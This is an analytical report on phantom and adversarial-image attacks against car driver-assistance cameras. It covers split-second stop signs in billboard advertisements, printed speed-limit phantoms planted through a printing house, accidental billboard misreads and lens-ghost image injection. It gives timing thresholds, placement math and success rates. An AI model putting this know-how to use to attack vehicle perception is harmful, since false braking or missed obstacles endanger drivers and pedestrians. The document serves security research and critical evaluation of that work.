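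Raising the threshold for braking would be a poor remedy, because it would also make the car less likely to brake for real pedestrians whom only the camera had detected. "Mitigating phantoms comes with a price," Nassi told WIRED, and he predicted that a system that ignored every object its other sensors missed would probably have some accidents. It would be better to improve the evidence, so that p falls close to zero for a projection and stays high for a person. On that view, Ars Technica was right about the braking and the researchers were right about the perception.

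The objection is much weaker for the lane test, because the car steered towards oncoming traffic, which a "better safe than sorry" policy would not justify. Ars Technica called the swerve the worst of the Tesla's responses but argued that the clip showed exactly what should happen, since the driver braked and took control once Autopilot went the wrong way. That reflects well on the driver rather than the car.

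The driver also had an advantage that a real victim would lack, because the test was staged and the car's owner was worried about what it might do. If a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) with its wheels 70 cm from the centre line turns 3 degrees towards the line, it moves sideways at about 0.7 metres a second and reaches the line in one second. An alert driver needs roughly that long to begin to react. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches on the road made lane-centring systems steer cars out of their lane within a driver's reaction time.

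Many drivers may not be alert. Ars Technica cited a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on, and 6% thought it was safe to nap.

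## A stop sign flashed inside a billboard advertisement, 2020

In October 2020, the Ben-Gurion researchers reported an attack that used no projector. They inserted a half-second image of a stop sign into a video advertisement. When they played the advertisement on a screen, a newer Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road.

The researchers present this as a new class of attack because it depends on timing. The attacker shows a plain stop sign and chooses only when it appears and for how long, whereas a sticker with a computed pattern stays in place for anyone to see. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, the security company's report on the team's 2021 talk, notes that the attacker needs to know only the display time. The sign must stay up long enough for the car to accept it but not long enough for the driver to notice, and the researchers measured only how long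 the car needs.

### How long the image must last

The researchers' projector showed 24 frames a second, and they made 24 videos, each showing a stop sign for a different duration, from a single frame to a full second. In the one-frame video, the sign appeared in the first frame of the first second, the second frame of the next second, and so on up to the 24th, with all other frames blank. In the two-frame video, it appeared in frames 1 and 2 of the first second, then frames 2 and 3 of the next, and so on, for 23 showings. The researchers projected the videos onto a white screen 2 metres in front of a Tesla Model X and calculated the share of showings the car detected at each duration.

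The sign appeared at different points in the second because a real phantom could appear at any moment, and its timing can affect whether the software accepts it. If a car's software examines one camera image every T milliseconds and accepts a sign after detecting it in k consecutive images, a phantom is certain to cover k images only if it lasts at least k × T milliseconds. With T at 100 milliseconds and k at 4, a 400-millisecond phantom always works. A 350-millisecond phantom covers three or four images, depending on when it starts, and works about half the time. Always starting the sign at the same point could have made a duration seem more or less effective than it was.

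The Tesla detected every phantom that lasted more than 416 milliseconds, or at least ten frames. Many designs would produce this result, such as one that requires four agreeing images about 104 milliseconds apart or one that requires ten about 42 milliseconds apart, and the experiment does not show which one the Tesla uses. The car may still detect shorter phantoms some of the time.

The longer the sign stayed up, the fewer times it was shown. A phantom of n frames fits into a second at 25 − n positions, so the one-frame sign appeared 24 times and the full-second sign once. The 24 videos contain 300 showings in five minutes. The table gives the lowest true detection rate that would leave a 1 in 20 chance of detecting every showing, and the distance a car covers at 60 km/h while the sign is visible.

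| Frames | Duration (milliseconds) | Showings | Lowest plausible rate if all succeed | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 24 | – | 0.7 m |
| 3 | 125 | 22 | – | 2.1 m |
| 9 | 375 | 16 | – | 6.3 m |
| 10 | 417 | 15 | 82% | 6.9 m |
| 12 | 500 | 13 | 79% | 8.3 m |
| 18 | 750 | 7 | 65% | 12.5 m |
| 24 | 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 16.7 m |

The ten-frame result is therefore based on 15 showings. A car that missed 18% of such phantoms would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 15 (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). The longer phantoms add some support, because the car detected all 120 showings of ten frames or more. If its detection rate was the same for all of them, that rate was probably at least 97.5%.

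Both figures hold only if the showings were independent, which is doubtful because they used one sign on one screen and followed each other closely. In the ten-frame video, the screen was blank for only 15 frames (625 milliseconds) between signs. If the car kept a detected sign on its display for longer than that, as several later production cars do, one detection could easily be counted as two. The screen was also 2 metres away, which is about the easiest possible view. The experiment establishes that the car can accept a stop sign within about 0.4 seconds, but 15 showings cannot support the figure of 100%.

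*Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* reports that the researchers found an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye 630. This fits the 100-millisecond limit the same group found in 2019. At 24 frames a second, two frames last 83 milliseconds and three last 125, so three frames is the shortest display that exceeds that limit.

The Tesla figure is more than three times as long, though the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The Tesla never failed to detect an image shown for longer than 416 milliseconds, whereas 125 milliseconds is a duration that fooled the Mobileye unit. Kaspersky explains that cars require a minimum duration to avoid false detections from, for example, dirt on a lens. A real difference would still make sense, because Tesla's system controls the car, which gave its designers more reason to require a longer one.

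### Why the car cannot simply wait longer

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a blog post about the research, proposed ignoring any image that lasts less than two frames or 5 milliseconds. That rule would stop neither attack, because the Mobileye phantom lasts three frames and the Tesla phantom at least ten. The minimum duration would have to be longer than half a second to have any effect.

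How much harder a car would have to brake after a longer wait depends on how early its camera sees the sign. A car at 60 km/h travels 16.7 metres a second. If it first sees a stop sign D metres before the line and takes t seconds to confirm it, it has D − 16.7t metres left to brake and must decelerate at 16.7² / (2 × (D − 16.7t)) metres per second squared.

If a car first sees the sign at 60 metres and confirms it in 0.416 seconds, it can stop gently, braking at 2.6 metres per second squared. Waiting a full second raises the braking to only 3.2, a difference passengers would hardly notice, but waiting two seconds raises it to a hard 5.2. If a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 35 metres away, confirmation in 0.416 seconds requires braking at 5 metres per second squared, and a one-second wait requires 7.6, close to an emergency stop on a dry road. After a two-second wait, the car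 has less than 2 metres left and runs the sign.

The wait can also make a system miss real objects. Another reader of Schneier on Security replied that blur, rain or a passing object may leave only a few usable frames of something important. The reader is not an authority, but arithmetic supports the point. If a detector finds a real sign in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, it has a 35% chance of finding the sign in ten particular frames in a row (0.9¹⁰) and only an 8% chance for 24 (0.9²⁴). Engineers can require detection in most frames instead of all of them, but then a phantom also needs to appear in only most of them.

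The same reader recalled the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian. In the reader's account, its software kept reclassifying the person and discarded the predicted path each time, and by the time it settled on a classification, a collision was imminent. Ignoring early detections until they are certain risks a similar delay. The risk is greatest with people, so a car could wait longer to confirm a speed limit than to confirm a pedestrian. The researchers measured the timing only for stop signs.

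A longer wait would still make the attack harder. If a car responded only to signs shown for a full second, the attacker would have to display the phantom sign for that long, and more drivers would see it. However, the car would also respond more slowly to real signs.

### The advertisement

For the demonstration, the team downloaded a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, added a stop sign to the upper left corner for 500 milliseconds, and played the result on a 42-inch television. The television stood in the middle of a road on the university campus and ran on power from another car. The researchers had the security department's approval and had closed the road. They engaged Autopilot at the start of the road in a Model X with HW 3, then Tesla's newest hardware version. As the car approached the screen, it registered the stop sign and stopped.

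This was a stronger reaction than the projected pedestrian had produced on the older hardware, when the car slowed by 4 mph. A stop sign calls for a complete stop and does not have to stay in view until the car reaches it, so a half-second image could cause a much longer manoeuvre. According to the abstract of *Phantom of the ADAS*, a phantom in a billboard advertisement also made the Mobileye 630 issue false notifications, so Nassi and colleagues fooled both products this way.

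According to the team's demonstration paper, the sign appeared for nine frames, which last 500 milliseconds only at 18 frames a second, an unusual rate for video. At 24 frames a second, they last 375 milliseconds, just below the threshold for certain detection. The demonstration could have worked at either duration, because the system can still detect a shorter phantom some of the time. If 500 milliseconds is right, the sign stayed up about 80 milliseconds longer than the timing experiment required.

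The size of the sign was no obstacle. A 42-inch television is about 52 cm high, so a sign filling a third of its height would measure about 17 cm. From 5 metres away, it would take up as much of the camera image as a 60 cm sign at 17 metres. On a billboard 4 metres high, a sign filling a third of the height would be 1.3 metres across and would look the same size from about 38 metres. This supports the team's view, reported by WIRED, that the technique would also work on highway billboards. But the team did not test this, and a real billboard stands beside the road and often high above it, where a car's software may give less weight to a stop sign.

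The television was a solid object in the road, and the car might have slowed for it even if the screen had been blank. The stop sign on the Tesla's dashboard is good evidence that the car detected the image, but it does not prove that the image alone caused the stop. Playing the original advertisement on the same screen would have settled this, but the demonstration paper describes no such run. It also gives no speed or braking distance, and it reports one success without the number of attempts.

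Nassi and colleagues interpret the result as the car prioritizing its camera over its depth sensors. Their pedestrian test is better evidence for that, because nothing solid stood where the car detected a person. In the billboard test, the camera detected a sign on a flat panel, and a real stop sign is also a flat panel, so the radar and ultrasonic readings may not have conflicted with the camera's detection.

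### Would a driver notice?

Half a second is long enough for someone looking straight at that corner of the screen to recognise a stop sign. The attack stays hidden only if people are looking elsewhere, so the researchers tried to predict where viewers look.

The researchers wrote an algorithm that finds the parts of an advertisement least likely to attract attention, so that the sign can go there. In the McDonald's advertisement, the sign went in a corner. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application for a defence against phantoms, explains that the phantom is placed in a block of the advertisement that a driver would notice less and is shown for the fewest frames the camera needs to detect it.

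The algorithm works from the pictures, so its output is a prediction about attention. Yisroel Mirsky told WIRED that "the driver won't even notice at all", but neither that article nor the demonstration paper describes a test with drivers. Nassi and colleagues came closest on the project's web page, published in January 2020, where they invited visitors to try to spot a phantom shown for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement. Those visitors were looking for the sign and were not driving, and the phantom appeared for much less time than the one that stopped the Tesla. Participants in the canopy-shadow study reported what they had noticed under simulated driving conditions, and a similar experiment with the advertisement would have been fairly easy to run.

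Drivers may notice the flashed sign in some cases and miss it in others. A driver approaching a junction is mostly watching the road and may pay no attention to a screen. But advertisers pay for digital billboards because people look at them, and the screens clearly catch the eye of passing motorists, according to a FairWarning article that Florida Bulldog carried. Putting the sign in a quiet corner of the advertisement may not hide it well either. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that people readily notice fast movement out of the corner of their eye, and a red octagon that appears and vanishes is a sudden change. An algorithm that looks for unremarkable parts of a picture may underestimate how noticeable that change is.

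The car can begin braking within half a second of the image appearing, so even a driver who saw the stop sign on the billboard might not prevent it. Seeing the sign would help mainly afterwards, because the driver could press the accelerator sooner and tell investigators what had happened. A driver who had not seen it would know only that the car had stopped for no apparent reason, as Mirsky warned.

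A split-second phantom may surprise its first victims, but it is unlikely to stay secret on a busy road. If each person who passes has only a 5% chance of noticing the sign, the chance that none of 100 people notices it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A dashboard camera that records 30 frames a second would also capture a half-second phantom in about 15 frames, and commenters on the blog expected such footage to end up online.

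### Taking over a real billboard

The researchers never hacked a billboard and said they had no intention of doing so. The attack they describe depends on someone else being able to hack one, and several news reports show that people have put their own pictures on public screens.

In May 2015, a lewd photograph of a naked man appeared among the advertisements on a digital billboard in the Buckhead district of Atlanta. Police said everything pointed to an outside hacker using a computer or the internet, according to WABE's *FBI, Atlanta Police Investigating Buckhead Billboard Hack*. The FBI joined the investigation, and a group of hackers later claimed responsibility. The Miami Herald lists two other cases alongside this one. In 2016, police in Jakarta arrested an IT analyst who, officials said, had hacked into a billboard and streamed a pornographic video on it. In 2018, the home page of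 a pornography site appeared on an electronic information display in Perth, Australia.

A case beside Interstate 75 in Auburn Hills, Michigan, is weaker evidence for a remote attack. Associated Press' *Motorists get eyeful as porn plays on electronic billboard* reported that a pornographic video played there for about half an hour; TribLive put it at 15 to 20 minutes. Police at first considered whether someone had hacked the system. Investigators then said that two people had apparently broken into a small building at the site and loaded the video onto a laptop connected to the screen, according to TribLive. Security cameras filmed two men in hooded sweatshirts. Nassi and colleagues cite a 2019 news article about men who hacked an electronic billboard and played pornography on it, evidently about this case. If so, the people in one of their examples went to the site and left visible traces,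 which the billboard attack is supposed to avoid.

These incidents show that outsiders can take control of a public screen, at least for a few minutes. The hijackers wanted attention, and drivers called the emergency services in both American cases. In Atlanta, the owner cut the power. A half-second stop sign might prompt no such calls, so it could stay in an advertisement for longer. But the claim that such an attack leaves no evidence is too strong, because a hacker who leaves no sticker at the roadside may well leave records on a network. In the Atlanta case, Associated Press (2015) reported that FBI agents were trying to identify and locate all the servers involved.

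Many billboards also differ from the television in the experiment because they show a series of still pictures. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Digital billboards get green light* (2007) describes American digital billboards as changing images every four to ten seconds, though that description is old. On such a screen, a half-second stop sign would interrupt a still picture, without the movement and cuts of a video advertisement to disguise it. The attacker would also need enough control over the system to change the picture eight to 20 times faster than normal.

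The car also has to be in the right place when the sign appears. Suppose a camera can detect the phantom over a 50-metre stretch of road, which a car at 60 km/h crosses in three seconds. If the sign appears for half a second in a 30-second advertisement that plays continuously, the car must be within that stretch for the whole half second. The chance of this for any given car is (3 − 0.5)/30, or about 8%. An attacker who did not care which car stopped could wait, because on a busy road one would soon be in position. To stop a particular car, the attacker would have to watch the road and trigger the image at the right moment, which takes more than inserting a few frames into a video file.

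Threatpost reported in early 2020 that the researchers knew of no phantom attacks outside their own experiments. The experiments had shown that a stop sign in an advertisement could stop a Tesla on a closed road, and outsiders had sometimes taken over real billboards, but nobody had combined the two.

Members of the same group later became less concerned about digital billboards. In 2022, *bAdvertisement* referred to "readily available countermeasures" against attacks on them and argued that the 2020 demonstration should encourage manufacturers to make the billboards more secure. The paper also judged that a printing house's computers would be easier to break into than a digital billboard, partly because the earlier work had made people aware of the danger. The researchers had a reason to stress this, since they were proposing an attack through printed advertisements, which requires no hacked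 screen or timing.

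## Printed advertisements and tests of later production cars

The phantom experiments of 2019 and 2020 fooled only two products, the Mobileye 630 and the Tesla Model X. The Ben-Gurion group's next attack, *bAdvertisement*, used printed advertisements instead of a projector or screen. The group again used a Mobileye 630, the only commercial system in the study, so evidence about other cars has to come from other sources.

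### A speed limit in a lottery advertisement

The attacker breaks into a computer on a printing house's network, for instance with a phishing email, and opens the file of an advertisement waiting to be printed. The attacker then alters part of the picture so that a driver-assistance system will detect it as a road sign while people see only the advertisement. The printing house prints the file, and someone puts the advertisement on a bus or a billboard without any further action by the attacker. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because the attacker tampers with a product before it reaches its users.

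The researchers first tested whether a sign's colour or surroundings affect detection. A version of Faster R-CNN detected a sign that differed from its grey background only in having a lower green value. For the Mobileye unit, they projected speed-limit signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The unit displayed them as real signs despite the implausible location. Because leaves are green, uneven and full of gaps, this result also partly answers the objection that the white screen used in the 2019 experiments gave the projector ideal conditions.

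For the full demonstration, the team chose a lottery advertisement whose winning numbers already looked much like speed-limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30, printed the result and stuck it to the back of a car to imitate an advertisement on a bus. A Renault Captur with the Mobileye unit followed that car around a closed parking lot, and the unit displayed a 30 km/h limit. In a second scenario, it displayed 50 km/h.

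The researchers present the second scenario as an attempt to make a car speed up, but the 50 was already in the original advertisement. The picture needed no tampering to produce that result, so the case is instead worrying because any car with the same unit might have misread the genuine advertisement. It also suggests that an attacker would have limited control, since the altered advertisement contained both a 30 and a 50 and the researchers do not explain what determined which one the unit displayed. They also do not report the number of attempts or the speed of the cars.

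*bAdvertisement* describes a bus advertisement that slows a group of cars and causes a traffic jam, but its evidence does not support this scenario. The Mobileye 630 only displays a notice. A traffic jam would require cars that adjust their own speed to the signs they read, and the team tested none.

A printed phantom stays in view the whole time, so it has to be disguised as something else. A driver behind the bus sees the 30 but takes it for a lottery number. The paper describes the change as unobservable to humans. It reports no test on viewers, but the claim is easy to believe here.

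An attacker cannot switch a printed poster on and off, and so cannot choose a victim or a moment. The poster acts on every susceptible car that passes, whereas the half-second stop sign of 2020 could in principle appear just as a lorry was close behind a particular car. The poster also remains as evidence, so an investigator can photograph it, drive past it again and compare it with the advertiser's original file.

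With a printed advertisement, the attacker does not have to time the phantom, because the picture is already there whenever a car arrives. Making the camera wait longer before it accepts a sign would hamper a split-second phantom, but it does nothing against a picture that stays up for weeks. One altered file can also put the same phantom on many buses.

Print also has an advantage over projection in daylight, which washes out projected images but not ink. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well printed pictures designed to pass for signs worked in different light. Their false stop sign succeeded 85.4% of the time on sunny days, 74.7% on cloudy days and 47.8% at night, but their false speed limit sign succeeded at least 96.6% of the time in all three conditions.

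### Cars that stopped for ordinary billboards

Some production cars have reacted to pictures that nobody had tampered with. On 14 April 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman wrote on Twitter that his Model 3 "kept slamming on the brakes" where there was no stop sign, according to the Taiwanese report *Tesla 自動駕駛無故自動煞停讓人怕爆*. After a few drives, he noticed a roadside billboard. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a stop sign next to an enormous police officer. Weedman filmed the car stopping for it.

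The 2020 demonstration was a single success with a television in the middle of the road. In this accidental case, Weedman's billboard stood at the roadside, and the car braked there on several drives. But the billboard's picture was permanent, so the case doesn't support the claim that showing an image for half a second is enough on a real billboard.

Other cases involved pictures that resembled traffic signals much less closely. In June 2020, a Tesla on Autopilot mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and stopped, causing no harm, according to OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020). That October, Schrader's *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (2020) described a car that mistook the round red letters of "Coop" on a waving flag for a stop light. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Teslas had also misread the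 moon, the sun and a truck carrying traffic lights.

All these cases occurred after Tesla released a feature in early 2020 that stops the car for traffic lights and stop signs. The feature was still in beta at the time of the press report, and owners had to switch it on. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the owner's manual, states that the car stops unless the driver confirms that it should continue, so a false stop sign leads to a stop by default. The manual also lists GPS data as an input alongside the forward cameras, but Weedman's car still stopped where no sign existed.

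Other makers besides Tesla have this problem. A Jalopnik writer once fooled a Mazda's sign recognition with a misspelled sign drawn in marker. Anecdotes like these cannot establish a failure rate, because owners film the billboard that stops their car but not the hundreds it passes normally.

The obvious remedy is to train the detector to ignore stop signs on billboards, but Jalopnik argues that the car might then also ignore a real stop sign that the camera sees in front of a billboard. That mistake would be worse than a needless stop, because the car could enter a junction without slowing.

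### How long cars remember a sign

The most systematic evidence on later cars comes from the sign-recognition study by Wang and colleagues, presented at a security conference in San Diego in early 2025. They tested four cars from top-selling brands and found that published sticker attacks rarely had any effect. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but that success did not carry over to other cars. The team's university describes stickers that hid real signs from some cars and stickers that made others detect signs that did not exist (UC Irvine, 2025).

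Three of the cars kept signs in memory until they passed them. This is sensible because a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign that still applies, but it favours attacks that create signs over attacks that hide them. Suppose a car gets n chances to read a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign with probability h at each chance succeeds overall with probability hⁿ, while one that creates a false sign with probability c at each chance succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

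With 20 chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds in only 12% of approaches (0.9²⁰), while a creation attack that works 10% of the time at each one succeeds in 88%. The true gap is probably smaller, because consecutive camera images look much alike and the chances are therefore not independent. The researchers found a difference in the same direction. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said that memory makes hiding a sign harder but makes spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected", according to UC Irvine. Ma and colleagues similarly calculate that their printed stop sign, which succeeded less than half the time at night, could reach 100% in a system with this kind of memory.

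Wang and colleagues did not test split-second phantoms, so the effect of memory on them has to be inferred. If a car at 60 km/h accepts a stop sign shown for half a second 50 metres ahead, and begins to brake gently as the image disappears, it will take six seconds to stop. Ordinary tracking, which holds an object for about three seconds at most, would drop the sign while the car was still travelling at 30 km/h, and the car could then speed up again. A car that remembers the sign until it reaches the location would brake to a complete stop, six seconds after the image disappeared.

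If this is right, memory could let an image affect the car after the attacker stops showing it. The attacker would still have to show the image for just as long, because the camera has to accept the sign before the car can store it. In the 2020 Tesla test, the camera accepted the sign every time only when the image lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. Cars may also apply a stricter standard before storing a sign than before displaying one.

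Sign memory can also inflate success counts in experiments. If a car already has a false sign in memory, it may display the sign on the next run without detecting it again, so ten recorded successes may come from a single detection. Ma and colleagues dealt with this by driving each car away from the site after every run until its memory was clear.

### Printed pictures that two more brands accepted

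Researchers tested sign-recognition systems in cars from two leading brands, which they did not name. They used an image generator and openly available detectors to design pictures that look like graffiti or logos but that detectors classify as a particular sign. They printed the pictures, placed them ahead of each car or to one side, and drove past ten times in each arrangement on a sunny afternoon while a passenger watched the displays. The cars showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

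The team does not give the number of runs behind that figure, but 29 successes out of 30 would match it. In that case, the true rate could plausibly be between about 83% and nearly 100%, still far above the older stickers' rate. The result applies only to what appeared on the display. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, and the researchers did not report that either car braked.

They studied braking in a simulator instead. Their false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while three older designs never did. One older design fooled a detector only within about 15 metres, which left too little time to affect the car's decisions, whereas the new one worked from up to 30 metres. The comparison illustrates Zhang and colleagues' warning that fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the whole car's behaviour.

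Software generated these pictures and most people do not see a sign in them, so they are not phantoms in the strict sense. Of 121 participants, 21% thought one of the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so the disguise is far from perfect.

In a further experiment, the team generated stop-sign pictures with one feature missing and tested them on a detector and on 100 people. The experiment helps to explain how people and detectors can classify the same picture differently.

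| Missing feature | Detector reported a stop sign | People recognised a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

People relied most on the word "STOP", which mattered least to the detector. Ma and colleagues conclude that detectors depend more on shape and colour. However, the detector's scores differed only moderately, and it still reported a stop sign in more than half of the pictures missing all four features. The lottery advertisement involves a similar mismatch, since a human reader uses the surrounding words to decide what the number 30 means.

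A detector should accept an ordinary picture of a road sign more easily than one of these disguised versions, so plain printed phantoms would probably fool the same two cars. The researchers did not test one on those cars.

### A picture that hides a wall

In 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, tested for the opposite error, in which an image hides a real obstacle instead of creating a false one. He put up a wall painted to look like the road, sky and surroundings behind it. According to InsideEVs, a Tesla Model Y drove through the wall, while a Lexus with LiDAR detected it and stopped.

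*Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) summarises several faults that critics found in the test. Rober had used basic Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance package. The video combined several takes, and the Lexus came from Luminar, a company that develops LiDAR.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test on a closed course with FSD on in every run. He used a 2022 Model Y and a 2025 Cybertruck, according to PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025). The Model Y did not detect the wall in any run, and the driver had to brake each time. The Cybertruck showed the obstacle on its screen early and stopped by itself every time.

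The Cybertruck had a newer computer, more detailed cameras and newer software that processed video at full resolution, so the test does not show which of these made the difference. The Model Y had the same generation of hardware, HW 3, as the car that stopped for the billboard advertisement in 2020. After five years of software updates, the system on that hardware still did not recognise this flat picture, at least in the slightly outdated version Paul used.

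The Cybertruck's result in Paul's wall test does not show that it would also ignore a phantom, because a car must stop to pass the wall test but keep going to pass a phantom test. If its designers had simply made it more likely to brake for anything unusual, it would do better against the wall and worse against a projected pedestrian. The Cybertruck may instead have become better at judging depth from its cameras, which would help in both situations, but Paul's test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

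Other sensors can also help more with the wall than with a projected pedestrian. LiDAR detects the wall's solid surface, which is a strong reason to stop whatever the camera image shows. With a projected pedestrian, LiDAR detects nothing standing in the road, and the car has to decide whether to rely on that or on the camera image. Dnistran notes that Tesla now uses only cameras, so its newer cars lack the radar that the Model X had when it braked for a projection.

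### Cars from 2024 to 2026, and attacks on real roads

None of these studies projected or flashed a phantom at a production car from the model years 2024 to 2026. The 2025 Cybertruck detected a painted wall, but that was a different kind of test, and Ma and colleagues do not give the model years of their two cars. It is therefore unknown whether a split-second stop sign would stop a current car.

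Newer research on related attacks has mostly not tested production cars. *PHANTOM* (2025) used anamorphic images, which look right only from a particular viewpoint, much like the distorted pedestrian in the 2020 Tesla test. Its driving tests took place in a simulator at 20 to 50 mph. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a vehicle that drives in front of the target vehicle and shows a changing series of computed patterns to lead the target to a destination the attacker chooses. The researchers tested this in a simulator and on a small model car. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and named limited real-world testing as one of the field's main gaps.

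Current cars still misidentify road signs. In *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, Woodard (2026) reported in November 2026 on a study of Tesla's FSD that found such errors among the system's faults. That is a reason to doubt that sign recognition has become too good to fool, but misreading a real sign is a different error from accepting a picture of one.

None of these studies and news reports describes a confirmed malicious phantom attack on a public road. The billboard, the restaurant sign and the flag all fooled cars by accident, and researchers, journalists or YouTubers ran the deliberate tests. This is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a victim might not recognise one. Weedman needed several drives to work out why the car kept braking, even though the billboard was there every time. A driver who went back to look for a half-second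 image would probably find an ordinary advertisement.

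## Images injected through the camera's own lens and sensor

A bystander could have seen every phantom described so far, although some lasted only a tenth of a second. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) instead shone a projector into the camera's lens to form a picture inside the camera. In one demonstration, a stop sign appeared in the camera's image, and YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, labelled it as one. Earlier remote attacks on cameras had mostly blinded them with bright light, which a system can easily detect. A later method, the moiré injection attack, exploits the colour filters on the image sensor.

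### Why the projector can't simply add a picture

A camera lens sends light from each direction to a different spot on the sensor. A projector aimed at the camera can cover a distant stop sign with a false picture only if its light arrives from the sign's direction, so the projector has to be in front of the sign, blocking it. If the projector is off to one side, the camera records a bright spot next to the sign.

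The researchers proved that an extra lens cannot close the gap between the sign and the projector, because it enlarges or shrinks the sign and the gap by the same factor. A pane of glass can merge two views, as a shop window shows both the goods inside and the street behind the viewer. The team altered the labels of signs this way with 55% success in the laboratory, but the glass has to be in front of the victim's camera.

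### How a lens ghost carries a picture

Most of the light that enters a camera passes straight through the lens. A small part reflects back and forth between the lens elements and reaches the sensor in the wrong place, where it forms a faint secondary image called a lens ghost. Photographs taken towards the sun often contain ghosts that look like pale polygons. Their shape comes from the aperture, the opening that lets light into the camera, so a six-sided aperture produces hexagons. Because light can reflect along several paths, one lamp can produce several ghosts.

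The team moved a flashlight around in front of a camera to find where ghosts appear. Each ghost lay on the line through the flashlight and the centre of the image, and the ratio of the flashlight's distance from the centre to the ghost's distance stayed constant. If the ratio is 2, a flashlight 300 pixels to the right of the centre and 120 above it produces a ghost 150 pixels to the left and 60 below. An attacker can therefore place a ghost over a real sign without blocking the sign. The light source may even be outside the camera's view.

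A projector can create a small picture inside a ghost because it sends out thousands of narrow beams in different colours, and several of them can enter the same ghost. An ordinary lamp sends the same colour in every direction, so each of its ghosts has only one colour.

The number of projector pixels in that picture is

P = N × S / ((h/w) × (d/r)²)

where N is the projector's total number of pixels, S is the area of light at the lens that ends up in the ghost, h/w is the height of the projected picture divided by its width, and d is the distance from projector to camera. The throw ratio, r, is that distance divided by the width of the projected picture, so a high throw ratio means a narrow beam. The bottom of the fraction is simply the area of the projected picture when it reaches the camera. Doubling the distance spreads the same pixels over four times the area and leaves a quarter as many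 in the ghost, while doubling the throw ratio has the opposite effect.

The team's projector had 1,024 by 768 pixels, or 786,432 in total, and S was 0.0156 square centimetres. With a throw ratio of 7.2, the picture covers about 145 square centimetres at one metre, so the ghost contains 786,432 × 0.0156/145, or about 85 pixels, roughly 9 by 9. At two metres it contains about 21 pixels, between 4 and 5 per side. At four metres it contains only about 5, too few to show the letters or octagonal outline of a stop sign.

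### Why the scene darkens

Ghosts are usually too faint to matter, but automatic exposure control helps the attacker. When a lot of light enters the lens, the camera shortens the exposure or narrows the aperture to avoid overexposing the image. Man and colleagues found that this dims objects in the scene to E/(E + I) of their normal brightness, where E is the ambient light and I is the projector's light at the camera.

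In a room with 300 lux of ambient light, a projector that adds 400 lux reduces the scene to 300/700, or 43%, of its normal brightness. The camera dims the ghost by the same factor, but stronger projector light also brightens the ghost, so its brightness is proportional to I × E/(E + I), where E is the ambient light and I is the projector's light. If the projector's light doubles to 800 lux, the scene, including the real sign, falls to 27% of its normal brightness, while the ghost of the false sign becomes about a quarter brighter.

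### Two kinds of attacker

The team tried both creation attacks and alteration attacks, which make the system misread a real sign, for example by reading a stop sign as a yield sign. They considered two attackers with different knowledge, neither of whom has access to the victim's camera or its images.

The "camera-aware" attacker owns a camera of the same type as the target's and uses it to measure where ghosts fall and how colours come out. The attacker then shrinks an ordinary picture of a sign to fit inside the ghost, and does not need to know anything about the software that will classify it. The method is close to a phantom attack because the picture is not a computed pattern.

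The "system-aware" attacker also knows the structure and parameters of the model that classifies the signs, so the attack is white-box with respect to the model, though the camera remains a black box. To create an adversarial example that reaches the camera as light, a program searches for the pattern Δ that minimises ‖Δ‖ + c × L, where ‖Δ‖ is the strength of the pattern, L measures how far the desired sign's score falls below the highest score of any other sign, and c sets the balance between the two.

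The program simulates the projector and camera during the search, because a pattern that works on the original pixels may fail once the lens has changed them. In the team's colour measurements, ghosts kept more blue light than red or green, so the computed patterns look blue. The program can only add light to the scene. Some high-resolution patterns still resembled the signs they stood for, such as the one for "added lane", which contained two vertical bars.

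### Results in the laboratory

The main experiments used a camera designed for automated driving and a classifier trained on eight American road signs. The classifier identified 96% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The researchers cut the ghost out of each captured image, ran the classifier on it and counted the attack as a success if the classifier identified it as the sign they had chosen. The table shows the results for the camera-aware attacker with a throw ratio of 20. The software column covers creation attacks in which the team added the picture to the image digitally instead of projecting it.

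| Distance | Pixels per side in the test | Pixels per side by the formula | Creation | Creation in software only | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 | 26 | 41% | 98% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 | 13 | 36% | 98% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 | 9 | 34% | 80% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 | 6 | 15% | 36% | 10% |
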